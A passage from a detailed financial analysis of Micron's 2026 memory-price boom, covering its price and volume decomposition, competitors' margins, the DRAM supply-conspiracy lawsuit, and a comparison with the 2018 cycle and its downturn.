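Micron's cash lagged its profit because customers pay some time after delivery. While prices climb, the payments coming in are for earlier, cheaper shipments. Operations generated $11.9 billion in cash in fiscal Q2 and $25.4 billion in fiscal Q3, less than net income in both quarters. The amount customers owed Micron tripled from $10.2 billion in November 2025 to $31.0 billion in May 2026. Even so, adjusted free cash flow rose from $3.9 billion in fiscal Q1 to $6.9 billion in Q2 and $18.3 billion in Q3.

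### Separating price from volume

In fiscal Q4 2025, Micron spent 54.3 cents to make each dollar's worth of memory it sold, and a year later it spent 13.0 cents. If the cost per bit and the product mix had stayed the same, prices would have had to rise to 0.543/0.130 = 4.2 times their old level to produce that change.

Revenue grew to 4.79 times its old level. Dividing that by the price multiple of 4.18 gives 1.15, so volume grew by about 15%. The cost of goods sold grew by the same percentage, as it must if each bit costs the same to make as before. About half of the volume growth came from the additional week, so volume per week would have risen by only 6% or 7%.

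At summer 2025 prices, 15% more memory would have brought in $13.0 billion of revenue and $5.9 billion of gross profit. Micron's actual revenue was $54.2 billion, and its adjusted gross profit was $47.2 billion. By this estimate, about $41 billion of each depended on higher prices.

This estimate depends on an uncertain assumption about cost. If the cost per bit fell by 10%, the price must have risen to 3.8 times its old level to produce the same margin, and volume must have grown by 27% to account for the revenue. If the cost per bit rose by 5%, the price must have risen to 4.4 times its old level and volume by 9%. In both cases, price explains far more of the revenue growth than volume does.

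A change in product mix is harder to allow for. Suppose a company sells 100 units of a basic product that costs $1 to make and sells for $2. The next year it sells 50 of these and 50 units of a premium product that costs $2 to make and sells for $6. Revenue rises from $200 to $400 and the margin from 50% to 62.5%, although neither product's price has risen and the company has sold no more units. The method used above would wrongly give a price rise of 33% and volume growth of 50%. When sales shift toward premium products that cost more to make, the method therefore overstates volume growth and counts some of the effect of the shift as a price rise.

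The rise in Micron's gross margin came entirely from higher margins within its four business units, not from a shift in sales between them. Cloud memory had the highest gross margin in fiscal Q4 2025, but its share of revenue then fell from 40% to 30%. If each unit had kept its old margin, the changes in revenue share would have lowered the company's margin by about 1.4 percentage points. A change in the products a unit sold could still have raised its margin, for example if high-capacity server modules made up more of its sales.

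### What Micron reported about prices and shipments

Micron gives changes in prices and bit shipments as approximate ranges such as "mid-60s", so the exact figures could be a point or two higher or lower. The fiscal Q2 figures come from Micron's March 2026 earnings call, the fiscal Q3 figures from its June call, and the fiscal Q4 figures from a report by Evertiq.

| Change from previous quarter | Fiscal Q1 2026 | Fiscal Q2 2026 | Fiscal Q3 2026 | Fiscal Q4 2026 |
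|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM revenue | about +20% | +74% | +67% | +27% |
| **DRAM average selling price** | **about +20% (estimate)** | **mid-60s %** | **low-60s %** | **high-teens %** |
| DRAM bit shipments | flat (assumption) | mid-single-digit % | low-single-digit % | mid-single-digit % |
| NAND revenue | +22% | +82% | +99% | +42% |
| **NAND average selling price** | **mid-teens %** | **high-70s %** | **mid-80s %** | **about +30%** |
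| NAND bit shipments | mid- to high-single-digit % | low-single-digit % | mid-single-digit % | about +10% |

The DRAM price for fiscal Q1 is an estimate that assumes all of that quarter's revenue growth came from higher prices. If shipments grew by 5%, the price rose by about 14%.

Over the four quarters, compounded increases raised the price of DRAM to about 3.8 times its fiscal Q4 2025 level and the price of NAND to about 4.9 times. NAND prices rose faster than DRAM prices in each of the last three quarters, which is why NAND's share of revenue grew. An overall average has to weight the two by revenue, because NAND is so much cheaper per bit that adding their bits together would be misleading.

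The next table compares this average with the price rise that would explain each quarter's margin if the cost per bit had stayed constant. The difference is an estimate of the change in cost per bit, including the effect of any change in mix.

| | Average price rise, from reported changes | Price rise needed at constant cost | Implied change in cost per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal Q1 2026 | 19% | 26% | −5% |
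| Fiscal Q2 2026 | 68% | 72% | −2% |
| Fiscal Q3 2026 | 67% | 66% | about 0 |
| Fiscal Q4 2026 | 21% | 16% | +4% |
| **Whole year** | **to 4.0 times** | **to 4.2 times** | **−3%** |

The simple estimate is fairly accurate. Prices rose to 4.0 times their old level, which implies that volume grew about 19%. The reported bit shipments compound to growth of about 12% for DRAM and 26% for NAND, or 15% weighted by revenue. Volume therefore grew by 15% to 19%, or 7% to 10% without the additional week, and the cost per bit ended the year unchanged or slightly lower.

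These are average selling prices, so they also reflect changes in product mix. Micron said a favorable mix contributed to the increases for both DRAM and NAND in fiscal Q2 and Q3. A customer buying the same product all year probably saw its price rise to somewhat less than four times the old level. Micron doesn't publish figures that would show how much less.

The quarterly figures also suggest that unit costs changed direction during the year. Costs fell in the autumn and winter, and in March Murphy said cost performance had helped raise the margin, though less than price and mix. Newer manufacturing processes probably helped lower costs. Micron was quickly moving DRAM production to 1-gamma, which it expected to account for most of its DRAM bits by mid-2026, and NAND production to a new generation, G9.

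The cost per bit seems to have risen by 3% to 5% in fiscal Q4. The estimates for earlier quarters, especially fiscal Q1, could be wrong by a similar amount, but the rise fits with the higher costs implied by Micron's guidance for fiscal Q1 2027, which suggests that costs began rising over the summer. Growing production of HBM4 could explain some of the rise, as could the higher bonuses, if Micron counted factory staff's bonuses as a manufacturing cost. If the cost per bit had stayed level, the price rises would have lifted the margin to about 87.5%.

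### Higher revenue on lower shipments

The price effect is easiest to see in the mobile and client unit, which sold less memory in each of the last three quarters. The table shows each unit's revenue, with its gross margin in brackets, for the quarters between the two endpoints.

| Business unit | Fiscal Q1 2026 | Fiscal Q2 2026 | Fiscal Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud memory | $5.3 billion (66%) | $7.7 billion (74%) | $13.8 billion (83%) |
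| Core data center | $2.4 billion (51%) | $5.7 billion (74%) | $11.5 billion (87%) |
| Mobile and client | $4.3 billion (54%) | $7.7 billion (79%) | $11.5 billion (87%) |
| Automotive and embedded | $1.7 billion (45%) | $2.7 billion (68%) | $4.6 billion (79%) |

Revenue in Micron's mobile and client unit tripled from $4.3 billion in fiscal Q1 to $13.1 billion in fiscal Q4, although bit shipments fell every quarter. The unit's average price per bit must therefore have more than tripled in nine months. Its margins imply that its cost of goods sold fell by about a third over the same period, from $2.0 billion to $1.3 billion.

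The automotive and embedded unit followed the same pattern more briefly. In fiscal Q2 its shipments fell, but its revenue rose 57% and its margin rose 23 percentage points. Its shipments grew again in fiscal Q3.

Mobile and client was also the first unit to overtake cloud memory, with a gross margin of 79% against 74% in fiscal Q2. Core data center followed a quarter later. Both overtook cloud memory while its margin was still rising. Cloud memory gained 18 points over fiscal Q2 and Q3, nine in each quarter, while the other units each gained between 33 and 36. Its margin then stayed at 83% in fiscal Q4.

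In both fiscal Q2 and Q3, Murphy attributed the higher margins in all four units to higher prices. He also cited a favorable mix for some units and lower costs for cloud memory in fiscal Q2.

### Unexpected revenue at the expected cost

Comparing Micron's results with its forecasts provides another test that doesn't rely on its descriptions of price changes. In fiscal Q4, revenue beat the forecast while costs matched it, which pointed to higher prices. The pattern was stronger in the previous two quarters.

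For fiscal Q2 2026, Micron forecast revenue of $18.7 billion and an adjusted gross margin of 68%, which implies a cost of goods sold of $6.0 billion. Actual revenue was $23.9 billion, $5.2 billion above the forecast, but the cost was still $6.0 billion. For fiscal Q3, Micron forecast revenue of $33.5 billion and a margin of about 81%, which implies a cost of $6.4 billion. Revenue was $8.0 billion above the forecast, but the cost was slightly lower than implied, at $6.3 billion.

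Across the four quarters, including the smaller surprises in fiscal Q1 and Q4, Micron's revenue exceeded the midpoints of its forecasts by a total of $18.5 billion. Its costs were about $0.2 billion below the total implied by the forecasts, a difference small enough to be due to rounding. Micron evidently predicted its shipments and production costs well each quarter, but it repeatedly underestimated the price of memory.

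Micron renegotiates many of its contracts every quarter, so a price increase could easily add 28% to a quarter's revenue in the roughly ten weeks that were left in fiscal Q2 when it issued its forecast. Selling a larger share of higher-priced products at the same total cost could produce a similar pattern, but the shift would have to be very large to add that much revenue so quickly.

Micron also had too little spare memory to meet a sudden increase in orders from stock. Its inventories stayed between $8.2 billion and $8.6 billion from August 2025 to May 2026. By May, it held 120 days' worth of inventory overall, and less than that for DRAM.

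### Why the last price rises added so little margin

A price rise can increase gross margin only by reducing the share of revenue spent on costs, and that share was already small by the spring of 2026.

| | Average price rise | Cost per dollar of revenue at end | Change in adjusted gross margin | Added revenue ($ billion) | Added gross profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal Q1 2026 | 19% | 43.2 cents | +11.1 points | 2.3 | 2.6 |
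| Fiscal Q2 2026 | 68% | 25.1 cents | +18.1 points | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| Fiscal Q3 2026 | 67% | 15.1 cents | +10.0 points | 17.6 | 17.3 |
| Fiscal Q4 2026 | 21% | 13.0 cents | +2.1 points | 12.8 | 12.0 |

Prices rose by almost the same percentage in fiscal Q2 and fiscal Q3, but the margin rose by 18 points in Q2 and only 10 in Q3. Each price increase cut the cost per dollar of revenue by about 40%, from 43 cents to 25 in Q2 and from 25 cents to 15 in Q3. A third price increase of 68% would have raised the margin from 84.9% to about 91%, a gain of only six points.

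Prices also rose by similar amounts in the first and last quarters, 19% and 21%, but the margin rose 11.1 points in fiscal Q1 and only 2.1 points in fiscal Q4. Changes in cost explain some of this difference. At a constant cost per bit, the gains would have been 8.7 and 2.6 points. The starting margin mattered much more. Each additional $1 billion of revenue came with almost five points of margin in fiscal Q1 and about a sixth of a point in fiscal Q4.

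Quarterly gross profit grew by $12.0 billion when the margin rose from 84.9% to 87.0%, compared with $10.1 billion in fiscal Q2, when the margin rose 18 points.

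## Why AI demand raised the price of all memory

In the second half of 2025, Micron's customers sharply increased their plans for AI data centers and the amount of memory they wanted to buy for them. Memory makers could not expand their factories nearly as fast. The shortage also reached phones, PCs and cars, because the same companies make memory for these products and for data centers, often on the same production lines.

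### How the shortage spread

An AI server uses several kinds of memory. HBM sits beside the AI processors, ordinary DDR5 serves the rest of the machine, and solid-state drives store the data. Micron also sells modules of LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, to data centers because these modules need only a third of the power of DDR modules. In December 2025, it was sending customers samples of a 192-gigabyte module that would let a rack of servers hold more than 50 terabytes of LPDDR. That is enough memory for more than 4,000 high-end phones with 12 gigabytes each.

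HBM also reduces the supply of other DRAM. Micron puts the "trade ratio" between HBM and DDR5 at three to one, which means that a bit of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as three bits of DDR5. If a factory that could make 100 units of DDR5 moves 20% of its wafers to HBM, it makes 80 units of DDR5 and 6.7 units of HBM, so its total output falls by 13%. In general, if a share *h* of the wafers goes to HBM and the trade ratio is *r*, total output falls by *h*(1 − 1/*r*).

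Micron expects the ratio to rise with each new generation of HBM. At four to one, the same 6.7 units of HBM would take 27% of the wafers and leave only 73 units of DDR5. Micron also forecast that annual HBM sales across the industry would rise from about $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028, more than the whole DRAM market was worth in 2024.

HBM does not explain the rise in NAND prices, because it is made of DRAM and does not use NAND wafers. Data centers took NAND supply from other customers more directly, by buying solid-state drives. Micron's NAND sales to data centers grew from just over $1 billion in fiscal Q1 2026 to nearly $10 billion in fiscal Q4, while its NAND prices rose to about 4.3 times their earlier level. The volume going to data centers must therefore have more than doubled, although Micron's total NAND shipments grew by only about 18%. If prices rose equally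 for everyone, the volume left for all other customers fell by about 40%.

New factories could not relieve the shortage quickly. Micron reported in December 2025 that cleanrooms, the large halls with filtered air where memory is made, were taking longer to build in every region. The industry had invested little after its 2023 losses, so it had few empty cleanrooms to fill with machines. Micron's next new factory, in Idaho, was not due to produce its first wafers until mid-2027. According to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*, SK Hynix also attributes the slow growth in supply to the long time it takes to build new plants, and to the increasing difficulty of advanced manufacturing processes.

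The industry's memory supply was still growing at about the previous year's pace when demand jumped. Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more DRAM and NAND bits in calendar 2026 than in 2025, similar to the growth in demand Micron had estimated for 2025.

### How much memory was missing

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in December 2025 that the company expected to meet only "half to two-thirds" of demand from its key customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron outlines grim outlook for DRAM supply in first earnings call*. Six months later, The Next Web's *Micron's revenue quadrupled* (2026) applied the same fraction to HBM alone. That article also gives Micron's 81% operating margin as its gross margin, so it is not a reliable source for what the company said.

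With demand at 1.5 to 2 times supply, prices had to rise until some buyers bought less or none. The size of the increase depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much buyers cut back when the price goes up. If purchases vary with price as *p*^(−*e*), where *e* is the elasticity, and buyers want *D* times the available amount, then the price must rise by a factor of *D*^(1/*e*).

Micron's average price in fiscal Q4 2026 was about 3.4 times its level in fiscal Q1. If that increase was just enough to close the gap Mehrotra described, the elasticity was between 0.33 and 0.57, and a 10% price rise would reduce purchases by only 3% to 5%. This estimate is rough. Demand kept growing during 2026, which would make the true elasticity higher. But customers who expect to receive only part of an order may ask for more than they need, so the true gap, and therefore the elasticity, may have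 been smaller. Still, low elasticity is plausible, because a server or phone doesn't work without memory, and a company building a costly data center won't leave it idle to save on one component.

Micron's choices provide evidence of a shortage without relying on what customers claimed to want. Shortly before the December call, it decided to close Crucial, the brand under which it sold memory modules and solid-state drives to consumers, while continuing to supply PC and phone manufacturers. Giving up a well-known brand as prices were rising makes sense only if Micron had more valuable uses for the chips. Even without Crucial, it did not expect to meet demand in any part of the market.

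The two business units that serve data centers brought in about 54% of Micron's revenue in fiscal Q4 2025 and 63% a year later. This share rose only modestly because other customers were also paying much more. Revenue from cars and other embedded uses grew to about 4.8 times the previous year's level, almost exactly as fast as Micron's total revenue.

TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026) reports that DRAM prices have risen more than fivefold since 2025, compared with about 3.8-fold for Micron's average DRAM price over the year to fiscal Q4 2026. The figures cover different periods and products. Micron's average includes HBM sold at prices agreed in 2025, which would hold it down.

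Few people in the industry foresaw how long prices would keep rising. In December 2025, the graphics card maker Sapphire expected them to stabilize within six to eight months, while the memory module maker Kingston expected further increases. Micron's DRAM prices were still rising the following summer, as Kingston had expected.

### Margins at the other memory makers

If an industry-wide shortage raised Micron's margin, its competitors' margins should have risen too. They should have risen much less if the cause was particular to Micron, such as better technology.

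The Korean companies publish operating margins with their headline results, so the table gives Micron's figures on both measures.

| | Latest quarter | Measure | A year earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandisk | to mid-2026 | Gross margin, adjusted | 26.4% | 84.6% |
| Micron | to 3 September 2026 | Gross margin, adjusted | 45.7% | 87.0% |
| Micron | to 3 September 2026 | Operating margin, GAAP | 32.3% | 80.7% |
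| SK Hynix | July to September 2026 | Operating margin | 47% | 80% |
| Samsung, whole company | July to September 2026 | Operating margin | 14% | 55% |
| Samsung, chip division | July to September 2026 | Operating margin | – | 72% |

Sandisk is the most informative case because it makes NAND but no DRAM, so it had no HBM to sell and no DRAM wafers to divert. Its margin still rose by 58 percentage points. If its cost per bit stayed constant, its prices would have had to rise to about 4.8 times their old level, close to the 4.9 times for Micron's NAND over Micron's fiscal year. About two-thirds of Sandisk's revenue growth from the previous quarter came from higher prices, and the rest came from volume and product mix.

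SK Hynix had almost the same operating margin as Micron. SK Hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won and operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion). According to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026), brokers had forecast revenue of 98.2 trillion won and operating profit of 77.0 trillion won. Both figures beat the forecasts by about 6.4 trillion won, so costs were close to what the forecasts implied. Micron's results show the same pattern, and higher prices are the most likely reason in both cases.

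SK Hynix's revenue grew to 4.3 times its level of a year earlier, while Micron's grew to 4.8 times, or about 4.4 times when measured as revenue per week. SK Hynix is the leading supplier of HBM, which probably explains why it began with a higher margin than Micron and grew more slowly. Micron's cloud memory unit also began with a higher margin and grew more slowly.

Net profit is a poor basis for comparison here because it includes gains and losses from outside a company's ordinary operations, which operating margin leaves out. SK Hynix's net profit was 38% of revenue, down from 52% a year earlier, even though its operating margin rose by 33 percentage points. In the third quarter of 2025, its net profit was larger than its operating profit, which is possible only with substantial gains from outside its ordinary operations.

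Samsung's figures are harder to compare because its chip division also makes processors and manufactures chips for other companies. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) gives the division's operating profit as 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion won. Memory accounted for 140.7 trillion won of that revenue, 5.3 times as much as a year earlier, according to 박's *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (2026). If the rest of the division broke even, Samsung's memory business had an operating margin of about 76%. That is four or five percentage points below Micron and SK Hynix, a small gap compared with how much all three companies' margins have risen. Samsung also reported that memory prices rose for every type of use, led by servers.

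Memory makers with different products, factories and shares of the HBM market all reached margins that would have been extraordinary a year earlier. This is strong evidence that Micron's margin wasn't caused only by factors specific to Micron. But an agreement among the makers to restrict supply could also have raised all their margins.

### The claim that the makers held back output

In June 2026, buyers in California sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in *Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics*, alleging that the companies conspired to limit the supply of conventional DRAM. The 17 plaintiffs include small businesses and individual consumers, according to *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit against Samsung* (Matei, 2026). They want to represent indirect purchasers, who bought DRAM through a shop or a device manufacturer rather than from the three makers.

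The plaintiffs argue that in a competitive market at least one maker would have increased output to win sales from the others, forcing them to follow. They allege that the three instead moved capacity to HBM together and used this as cover for cutting production of DDR3 and DDR4, the older generations of ordinary DRAM (James, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing*). They also point to questionnaires asking customers how they planned to use the DRAM they ordered. One customer said all three makers introduced nearly identical questionnaires at almost the same time.

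The accusation has some weight because Samsung, SK Hynix and others pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002. But under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law on which the suit relies, similar behavior by competitors is illegal only if they agreed to it. James (2026) notes in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* that federal courts have twice declined to infer an agreement from parallel production cuts, including in litigation that began in 2018.

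In November 2026 Judge Noël Wise denied the DRAM makers' joint motion to dismiss the price-fixing lawsuit and distinguished it from the earlier litigation, which a federal appeals court had rejected in 2022, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026). She found evidence of collusion "plausible" and compared the companies to "hawks flying in formation", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*. Wise has not found that the makers colluded, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim.

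On its December 2025 earnings call, six months before the suit, Micron said it was ordering equipment earlier, installing it faster and getting as much as it could from its existing factories. It said it was "disappointed" that it could not meet demand. It had raised its planned capital spending for fiscal 2026 from $18 billion to $20 billion, and eventually spent $27.4 billion. On the older products at issue in the suit, Micron said it was investing in a factory in Manassas, Virginia, to provide long-term supplies of DDR4 and its low-power equivalent for cars and industrial equipment.

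Spending 50% more than planned is hard to reconcile with a general effort to restrict output. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about conventional DRAM, because Micron intended the first $2 billion increase mainly for HBM and its newest DRAM process. Micron also promised to remain "disciplined" in its spending. Investors like to hear that, but the plaintiffs could read it as a signal to competitors.

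The plaintiffs' argument that one maker would have broken ranks also has a weakness, because a maker that raised output alone might gain little or even earn less. Hunt (2026), in *"DRAM oligopolists" are working together to inflate prices and choke supply*, puts the three companies' combined share of DRAM supply at roughly 90%, or an average of 30% each. If a maker with 30% of the market raises its output by 10%, total supply rises by 3%. With the elasticity estimated above, the price falls by 5% to 9%, and the maker receives the lower price on everything it sells. Starting from a gross margin of 87%, its gross profit would end up between 1% lower and 4% higher.

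A large maker therefore has little reason to expand quickly, even without an agreement with its competitors. For a maker with 5% of the market, the same 10% increase in output would raise gross profit by 8% or 9%. This is consistent with The Next Web's report that the Chinese company ChangXin is expanding aggressively in the consumer DRAM that the three large makers have given lower priority. The calculation weakens the case for a secret agreement, but it also suggests that AI demand only partly explains such high prices. If the market had been split among ten DRAM makers of equal size, each would have had more to gain from expanding, and the shortage might have been milder.

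By mid-2026 Micron was earning less on HBM than on ordinary DRAM, so a company acting in its own short-term interest would have moved wafers back to DDR5. The plaintiffs could treat Micron's failure to do so as a sign of coordination. But Micron's early contracts for 2026 fixed the volume of HBM as well as the price, and it had good reason to keep customers who would be buying HBM for years.

NAND has more large suppliers than DRAM and is not covered by the suit, yet Micron's NAND prices rose more than its DRAM prices. A surge in data center demand was evidently enough to multiply NAND prices almost fivefold without the alleged DRAM conspiracy, so demand could also explain the rise in DRAM prices.

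Each maker had an honest reason to send questionnaires asking what customers wanted the memory for, because in a shortage some buyers order more than they need or resell what they get. That shared reason could explain why all three asked at about the same time, but it explains the nearly identical wording less well. The makers' internal documents and communications with one another could show whether they had a secret agreement. Price data can't, because scarcity, independent caution and a secret agreement would all push prices up.

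### Who pays for the higher prices

Phone and PC makers are paying much more for less memory. Shipments from Micron's mobile and client unit fell, but its revenue in fiscal Q4 2026 was over $9 billion higher than a year earlier. TechSpot says memory is the main cause of recent price increases for PCs, game consoles and other devices.

Higher memory prices affect cheap devices most, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. Suppose a $200 phone contains $30 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $80. If the price of memory quadruples, the cheaper phone costs $90 more to make, or 45% of its selling price. The more expensive one costs $240 more, or 24%. Manufacturers can raise prices, put less memory in each device, accept lower profits or stop making the cheapest models. In December 2025 Micron still expected PC sales to benefit from new demand in 2026, with memory shortages affecting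 only some shipments. By September 2026 it was warning that both PC and phone sales could fall by double-digit percentages.

Samsung both sells and buys memory. In the quarter when its chip division earned 106.5 trillion won, its phone and network business lost 0.6 trillion won and its television and appliance business lost 0.2 trillion won. 박 does not give a reason for the losses, but expensive memory is a likely cause of the phone loss.

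Data center customers still paid the most in dollars, but their costs rose unevenly. Nvidia and Google use HBM in their AI processors, and early contracts protected buyers of Micron's HBM from rising prices in 2026. Companies buying DDR5 and solid-state drives for the rest of a server had less protection, as did PC makers that renewed their contracts every quarter. When HBM prices rise in 2027, Micron's increase will add less to Nvidia's costs than increases by Micron's competitors, because Micron has the smallest share of Nvidia's HBM4 orders.

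## The record margin of 2018 and its fall

Orders from cloud companies also helped set off an earlier memory boom. Between 2016 and 2018, Micron's gross margin tripled to about 61%, a company record that stood until the quarter ending in February 2026. The margin halved within a year of the 2018 peak.

### Two years of rising prices

SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, says the upswing began in the second half of 2016. Micron had just finished a poor year with a small net loss. The figures below come from Micron's annual report for fiscal 2018, *10-K 2018 Document* (2018).

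| | Fiscal 2016 | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 12.40 | 20.32 | 30.39 |
| Gross margin, GAAP | 20% | 42% | 59% |
| Net income, GAAP ($ billion) | −0.28 | 5.09 | 14.14 |
| Change in average DRAM price | – | about +20% | about +35% |
| Change in DRAM volume | – | about +50% | about +20% |
| Change in NAND volume | – | about +65% | about +40% |

Cloud companies were building data centers quickly and putting more DRAM in each server, while phone makers were adding memory to each phone. By June 2017, DRAM prices had risen 14% in a quarter, which Fortune (2017) attributed to cloud demand and a steadier PC market. Three months later, Micron's new chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expected the industry to stay "moderately undersupplied" for the rest of the year, according to Fortune (2017).

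Supply was growing, but each new generation of chips needed more cleanroom space and capital spending than the last. The industry's DRAM output rose by slightly more than 20% in calendar 2018, about the pace Micron expected for 2026.

Falling costs mattered much more in this boom than in the later one. Micron's cost per dollar of revenue fell from 80 cents in fiscal 2016 to 41 cents in fiscal 2018, so the ratio of price to cost rose 1.94-fold. DRAM prices rose only 1.62-fold over those two years and NAND prices fell, so unless the product mix changed a lot, the cost per bit must have fallen by at least 16%.

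### The peak quarter

In fiscal Q4 2018, which ended on 30 August, Micron had revenue of $8.44 billion and GAAP net income of $4.33 billion, according to Micron (2018). Its gross margin was 61.0% under GAAP and 61.4% adjusted. The gross margin was 71% on DRAM and 48% on NAND.

Prices had already stopped rising. Micron reported in its *Fiscal Q4 2018 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2018) that the average DRAM price was flat for the quarter and the NAND price fell by a mid-teens percentage. The margin still reached a record because costs fell faster than prices. The DRAM margin rose from 69% to 71%, which at a flat price implies that the cost per bit fell by about 6%. The implied fall in NAND cost per bit is about 16%, including the effect of a better product mix.

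Micron also said on that call that it would stop publishing separate gross margins for DRAM and NAND because it considered them commercially sensitive. Its 2026 results therefore don't show how much it earns on each.

### The fall, quarter by quarter

The figures in this table come from Micron (2019) and the company's other releases and earnings calls from that year.

| | Fiscal Q4 2018 | Fiscal Q1 2019 | Fiscal Q2 2019 | Fiscal Q3 2019 | Fiscal Q4 2019 |
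|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 8.44 | 7.91 | 5.84 | 4.79 | 4.87 |
| **Gross margin, adjusted** | **61.4%** | **59.0%** | **50.2%** | **39.3%** | **30.6%** |
| Gross margin, GAAP | 61.0% | 58.3% | 49.1% | 38.2% | 28.6% |
| Net income, GAAP ($ billion) | 4.33 | 3.29 | 1.62 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Change in DRAM price | flat | − high single digits % | − low 20s % | almost −20% | – |
| Change in NAND price | − mid-teens % | − low to mid-teens % | − mid-20s % | − mid-teens % | – |
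| Inventory at end ($ billion) | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

In September 2018 Micron mentioned a "limited inventory adjustment" at a few customers and a shortage of PC processors that reduced the number of PCs needing memory. By December the adjustment had spread to cloud, graphics and enterprise customers. Micron explained in its *Fiscal Q1 2019 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* that some customers had built up large stocks of DRAM during the long rise in prices. Once supply caught up with demand, they used those stocks and bought less.

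Orders can fall sharply this way even if customers use as much memory as before. A company that reduces its stock of memory from six weeks' worth to four can skip two weeks of purchases, which cuts its orders for that quarter by 15%. Demand from cryptocurrency miners and buyers of expensive phones was weakening too.

Revenue fell fastest in fiscal Q2 2019, by 26% in one quarter, because DRAM prices and shipments both dropped. Micron idled about 5% of both its DRAM and its NAND production. It and its competitors had also cut their capital spending plans, but Micron noted in its *Fiscal Q2 2019 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2019) that these cuts had not yet slowed the industry's output. The NAND glut came from manufacturers' move to chips with 64 layers of memory cells, which let them produce many more bits.

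In May 2019 the US government restricted sales to the Chinese phone and network company Huawei, and Micron suspended shipments to Huawei for several weeks. Micron estimated in its *Fiscal Q3 2019 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2019) that without the restrictions, revenue would have reached the top of its guidance, about $0.2 billion above the actual figure. Quarterly revenue had by then fallen $3.65 billion from its peak, so the restrictions explain little of the decline.

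By then DRAM prices had fallen by a little over 40% in three quarters and NAND prices by about 45%. Micron's cost per bit had fallen by roughly 10%. If that cost had stayed level, the adjusted margin for fiscal Q3 2019 would have been about 33% instead of 39%.

Revenue rose 2% in fiscal Q4 2019, but the adjusted cost of goods sold rose 16%, so Micron was selling more memory at lower prices. If the cost per bit was constant, prices fell by about 13%. They probably fell further, since Micron was still reducing its cost per bit.

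Micron's quarterly GAAP gross margin fell by 53% of its starting value within a year, and its adjusted margin fell by 50.1%. Most of the difference comes from $47 million of severance pay, which the adjusted figure excludes. The annual averages show a smaller drop, with the adjusted margin falling from 59.2% in fiscal 2018 to 46.9% in fiscal 2019. Quarterly net income fell by 87%.

Micron's revenue and adjusted gross margin were within the ranges it forecast one quarter ahead for the first three quarters of fiscal 2019, and above them in the fourth. Its longer forecasts were much less accurate. In September 2018 it expected DRAM profitability to "remain strong" through fiscal 2019. Murphy's September 2026 prediction that the margin would rise through fiscal 2027 looks just as far ahead, so Micron's good record on next-quarter guidance is little reason to trust that prediction.

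The margin had not yet hit its low point at the end of fiscal 2019. Micron forecast an adjusted gross margin of 26.5% for the next quarter, and in its *Fiscal Q1 2020 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2019) it said it expected its results to bottom out in the quarter after that.

### The claim that the cycle had changed

Throughout 2018 Micron argued that the memory industry had become steadier. In March it called the DRAM market "very different from the PC-dominated market of the past" in its *Fiscal Q2 2018 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2018). In May it promised "sustained positive industry dynamics" in the slides for its investor event, *Strong, and Getting Stronger* (2018). Mehrotra spoke of "structural change" and "a stable environment" in an interview that week, but the headline, *Micron CEO Touts End of Volatile Memory Cycle as Shares Surge*, was stronger than his words. In September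 he predicted that the ups and downs would be "more dampened than in the past", which still allowed for a cycle.

It was reasonable to expect this because only three large DRAM makers remained, demand came from more kinds of customer, and increasing supply cost more than before. But on the day Micron announced its record, De Maesschalck (2018) noted in *Is this time different for the DRAM market?* that other analysts still saw DRAM as a commodity whose price would keep swinging violently.

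Some warning signs were already visible. According to SEMI, NAND prices had been falling since the first quarter of 2018. Electronic Design reported that other memory makers were building factories and the industry would spend about $54 billion on memory production that year. As prices fell, BloombergQuint's *Chips Growth Looks Set to Stall* cited analysts who thought the chip industry relied too much on data center construction.

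Investors seem to have doubted Micron's argument too. In May 2018 Mehrotra called the company's share price "low" at seven times earnings. Shares usually trade at such a low multiple when investors expect earnings to fall. Micron's GAAP earnings per share then fell from $11.51 in fiscal 2018 to $5.51 in fiscal 2019.

Mehrotra's reasons were mostly sound, but they didn't account for customers' stockpiles. Selling to several kinds of customer helped less than he expected because cloud companies, graphics card makers and PC makers all reduced their stocks around the same time. In June 2019 he blamed an "unprecedented" combination of events. The trade restrictions were unusual, but customers have often bought too much memory during a shortage and then stopped buying.

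Micron's fiscal 2019 results did not clearly contradict the prediction of a milder cycle. The company made a profit in every quarter, and even its lowest quarterly margin was well above the 20% of fiscal 2016. The heavy losses of 2023 showed that the prediction was wrong. Micron made a similar claim during the AI boom, telling investors that AI had "structurally transformed" the industry, according to Kiplinger's *Investors Grapple with an Extraordinary Memory Chip Boom*, but Kiplinger expects the cycle to continue.

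### The buyers' lawsuits

During the boom, US buyers sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, alleging that the three had conspired to restrict DRAM supply between 2016 and 2018. Some had bought DRAM directly from the makers, and others had bought products containing it.

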